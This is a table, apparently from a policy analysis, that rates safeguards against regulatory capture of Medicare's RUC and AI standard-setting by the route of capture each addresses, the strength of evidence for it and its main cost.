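| Safeguard | Route of capture it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
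|---|---|---|---|
| More seats for other groups | Self-interest, culture | Weak: no clear effect from the RUC's added seats, and calculations predict a small one | Lost expertise, if insiders leave |
| Disclosure | Self-interest | Indirect: it has helped outsiders trace influence, but no study shows better decisions | Less candour, if individual votes are public |
| Public comments | Information | Mixed: they bring in outside evidence, with uncertain effect on rules | Officials' time |
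| Measured data | Information | Strong for finding errors in procedure times; weak for intensity and for AI | Slow collection; misses work that leaves no record |
| Independent review body | Self-interest, information | Limited: untried in Medicare, one clear success with European AI standards | Extra months; few disinterested experts |
| In-house staff with power to write the rule | Information | Moderate: CMS has set its own values, with some mistakes | Salaries; some loss of industry knowledge |
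| Independent drafters | Self-interest, information | Moderate: Harvard's original scale and the European code | Permanent funding |
| Licensed private verifiers | Information | Very weak: untried for AI, and credit-rating agencies are a bad precedent | Government still needs its own experts |
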